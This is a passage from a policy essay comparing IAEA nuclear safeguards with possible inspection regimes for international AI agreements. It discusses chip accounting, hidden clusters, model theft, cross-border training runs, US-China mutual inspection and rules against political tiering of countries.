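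For wider access, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests visits to suspect sites, infrared images and records from companies that supply data centres. It also proposes checking data centre designs, as the IAEA checks plant designs, which could reveal a hidden room with a second cluster. But AI inspectors would have no equivalent of the IAEA's environmental samples. A cluster that has been removed may leave cooling pipes and a large electricity bill, but nothing that shows which model it trained. A day's notice would therefore weaken AI inspections more than it weakens the IAEA's.

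**The yearly conclusion.** Suppose that Ardia has bought 100,000 advanced chips since the agreement began, and inspectors can account for 99,000. The other 1,000 may have failed and been scrapped, or they may be in a warehouse. A 1 per cent gap would be small in most inventories, but 1,000 chips are enough for a cluster that satellites would probably miss. Ardia could earn the conclusion only by also keeping track of broken and discarded chips.

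A conclusion about a country's computing would still be easier to defend than one about what its models can do. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification work, AI capabilities are outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. The summary also suggests whistleblower programmes as a source of evidence, which would be especially useful for a training run that left no physical trace.

**The analysis of routes.** A group in Belmark could misuse the declared data centre, build a hidden cluster, rent computing abroad, or steal an existing model and train it further. If a dangerous capability took 10²⁶ operations to train from scratch, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about three years. If the group stole a model and needed only 10²³ further operations, the Scher draft's limit for such training, the same cluster would need little more than a day. Trager and colleagues warn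 that determined states can steal models, and that running a model takes far less computing than creating one. Inspectors who ranked the routes by how long they take would therefore have to check how well companies protect their models before counting any more chips.

The IAEA uses a closed list of six factors, most of which translate easily to AI. The state's fuel cycle becomes its chips and data centres, and the national accounting system becomes the AI regulator. The factor about which measures inspectors can use would depend partly on how a country builds its data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that inspectors cannot learn much from a site's total power use if other power-hungry work shares the building, and that inspections are harder on a military base. Inspectors can see for themselves whether either condition applies. A closed list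 for AI licensing would rule out the kind of foreign-policy criterion that BIS used in 2025.

### Where the analogy strains

Computing power is less suited to inspection than nuclear material. Eight kilograms of plutonium is a significant quantity in any country and any decade, whereas the computing needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Checking an inventory can reveal that plutonium has been stolen, but not that a model has been copied, because the original is still there. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) points out that the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors have to judge whether a capability is dangerous rather than check whether a substance is present.

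Unlike a reactor, a training run can be split between countries. Suppose a developer in Ardia trains a model with 10²⁶ operations, half in Ardia and half in Belmark. If the licence threshold is 6 × 10²⁵ operations, neither data centre reaches it. Trager and colleagues would require operators to report frontier training, partly so that regulators could spot such splitting, but this works only if the two regulators compare reports. Under a country tier, the developer could also use Ardia, where inspectors come once a year, for the work it least wants them to see.

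The licensing body would also have to decide which country's standing counts: the developer's, the chip host's or the customer's. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) describes the general problem that private firms make many of the most important decisions about frontier AI, and state authority no longer matches where that power lies. One solution is to license the whole run and apply the strictest conditions of any country involved. That closes the gap, but an Ardian developer might then avoid Belmark.

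A more serious difficulty is that frontier developers are concentrated in the United States and China. The NPT can work even though the five nuclear-weapon states accept safeguards only through voluntary offers, because its safeguards exist to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Trager and colleagues add that the nuclear powers share an interest in that aim, whereas the leading AI states have more divergent interests. If an AI agreement copied the voluntary offers, inspectors would check Belmark's warehouses, but the companies producing the most capable models could refuse inspection.

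Neither China nor the United States is ready to fill the gap by itself. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog*, China has no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier AI, and responsibility in the United States is similarly unclear. A US executive order of June 2026 began setting up a classified evaluation process focused on cyber risks, but companies take part voluntarily.

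Arms control is a better precedent than the voluntary offers. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked the trucks that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The Americans stayed for thirteen years. Each superpower accepted binding inspection because the other did too. The United States and China could inspect each other's largest data centres on similar terms, whatever system applied to other countries.

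Andersson Sundén and colleagues nevertheless favour a new international inspectorate for a treaty with many members. They studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and found that treaties between two states used the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time, while treaties with more members used an institution's inspectors in 47 per cent of cases. They also warn that states tend not to request a formal challenge inspection when the suspect's patron is a great power. They propose letting unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. Someone would still have to set the threshold for that trigger, and an innocent company with a sudden rush of customers could cross it.

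The remaining difficulty is that inspectors' conclusions could become wrong within months. The hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s needs about three years for its 10²⁶ operations today. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing required falls by two-thirds a year. At that rate, the same cluster would need about one year if it started a year from now, and about six weeks if it started in three years. On the IAEA's scale, the route would move from medium term to near term in about five months, even if no one in the country bought a chip.

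Nuclear institutions have never had to work at that pace. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* points out that the model agreement for comprehensive inspections came thirteen years after the IAEA was founded. An AI inspectorate would have to review each country every few months and would need skilled people to do it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put international inspectors' pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

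### Rules against political tiering

Governments could reduce the risk of favouritism by including in an AI agreement, from the start, some of the protections that the IAEA's critics asked for, though each has drawbacks.

Experts in the Nuclear Threat Initiative collection wanted the IAEA's Board to get a complete list of the factors used to set each country's inspections. An AI agreement should publish both its list and how much each factor changes inspections, for example how many extra visits follow from a report that is two months late. That would let governments compare their treatment, but it would also help violators. If searches concentrate on clusters of more than 1,000 chips, a careful violator will build one with 900. Inspectors would also have to ignore a new warning sign until somebody added it to the list.

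The governing body should approve the factors before staff use them. Russia complained that the IAEA's Board never approved the state-level concept, and a vote at the start would have prevented that complaint. Seeking approval would cause delay, and perhaps deadlock if rivals have a veto. The IAEA took four years to get from the start of Programme 93+2 to an approved Additional Protocol. In that time, at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the computing needed for a given AI capability would fall to about one-eightieth of its original level. To reduce the effect of delays, the governing body could approve the factors and a maximum number of extra inspections, and let staff adjust technical thresholds within those limits.

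**The inspectorate should give the country its reasons.** Belmark should learn how the inspectorate assessed it on each factor and what would improve the result. The inspectorate could withhold its search plans and sources, as the IAEA does, and still explain that Belmark gets an extra visit because its regulator has inspected no data centres this year. Belmark would have to take some of the reasoning on trust because it couldn't see the withheld material.

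Belmark should be able to appeal. A panel modelled on the proposed safeguards auditor for the IAEA could hear its complaint and order a change. If the extra inspections stopped during a six-month appeal, a violator would have six months with fewer checks. Continuing them would subject an innocent Belmark to about four more person-days of inspection, which is a small burden.

The harm would be much greater if a country's tier also decided whether its companies could buy chips or train models, as the US country groups of 2025 partly did. Six months without chips could ruin a company that had done nothing wrong. This is a good reason to use country tiers only to set how much inspection a country gets, and to make permission depend on the company and the site. But a country that obstructed inspectors would then face only more visits, which it could also obstruct, so the agreement would need a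 separate penalty for refusing access.

Every large data centre should get a minimum number of visits, including those in the United States, China and countries with excellent records. This protects Belmark from being the only country inspected, and everyone else from a dishonest company in Ardia. It also takes the most inspector time of the five rules. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. Visiting each three times a year, at four person-days a visit, would take about 4,000 to 16,000 person-days a year. The IAEA spent about 14,000 days in the field in 2023.

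Extending the minimum to sites above 0.1 megawatts would bring in at least 10,000 data centres and require at least 120,000 person-days of inspection. A common minimum is therefore practical only for the largest sites, and inspectors would have to find most small clusters by searching the country.
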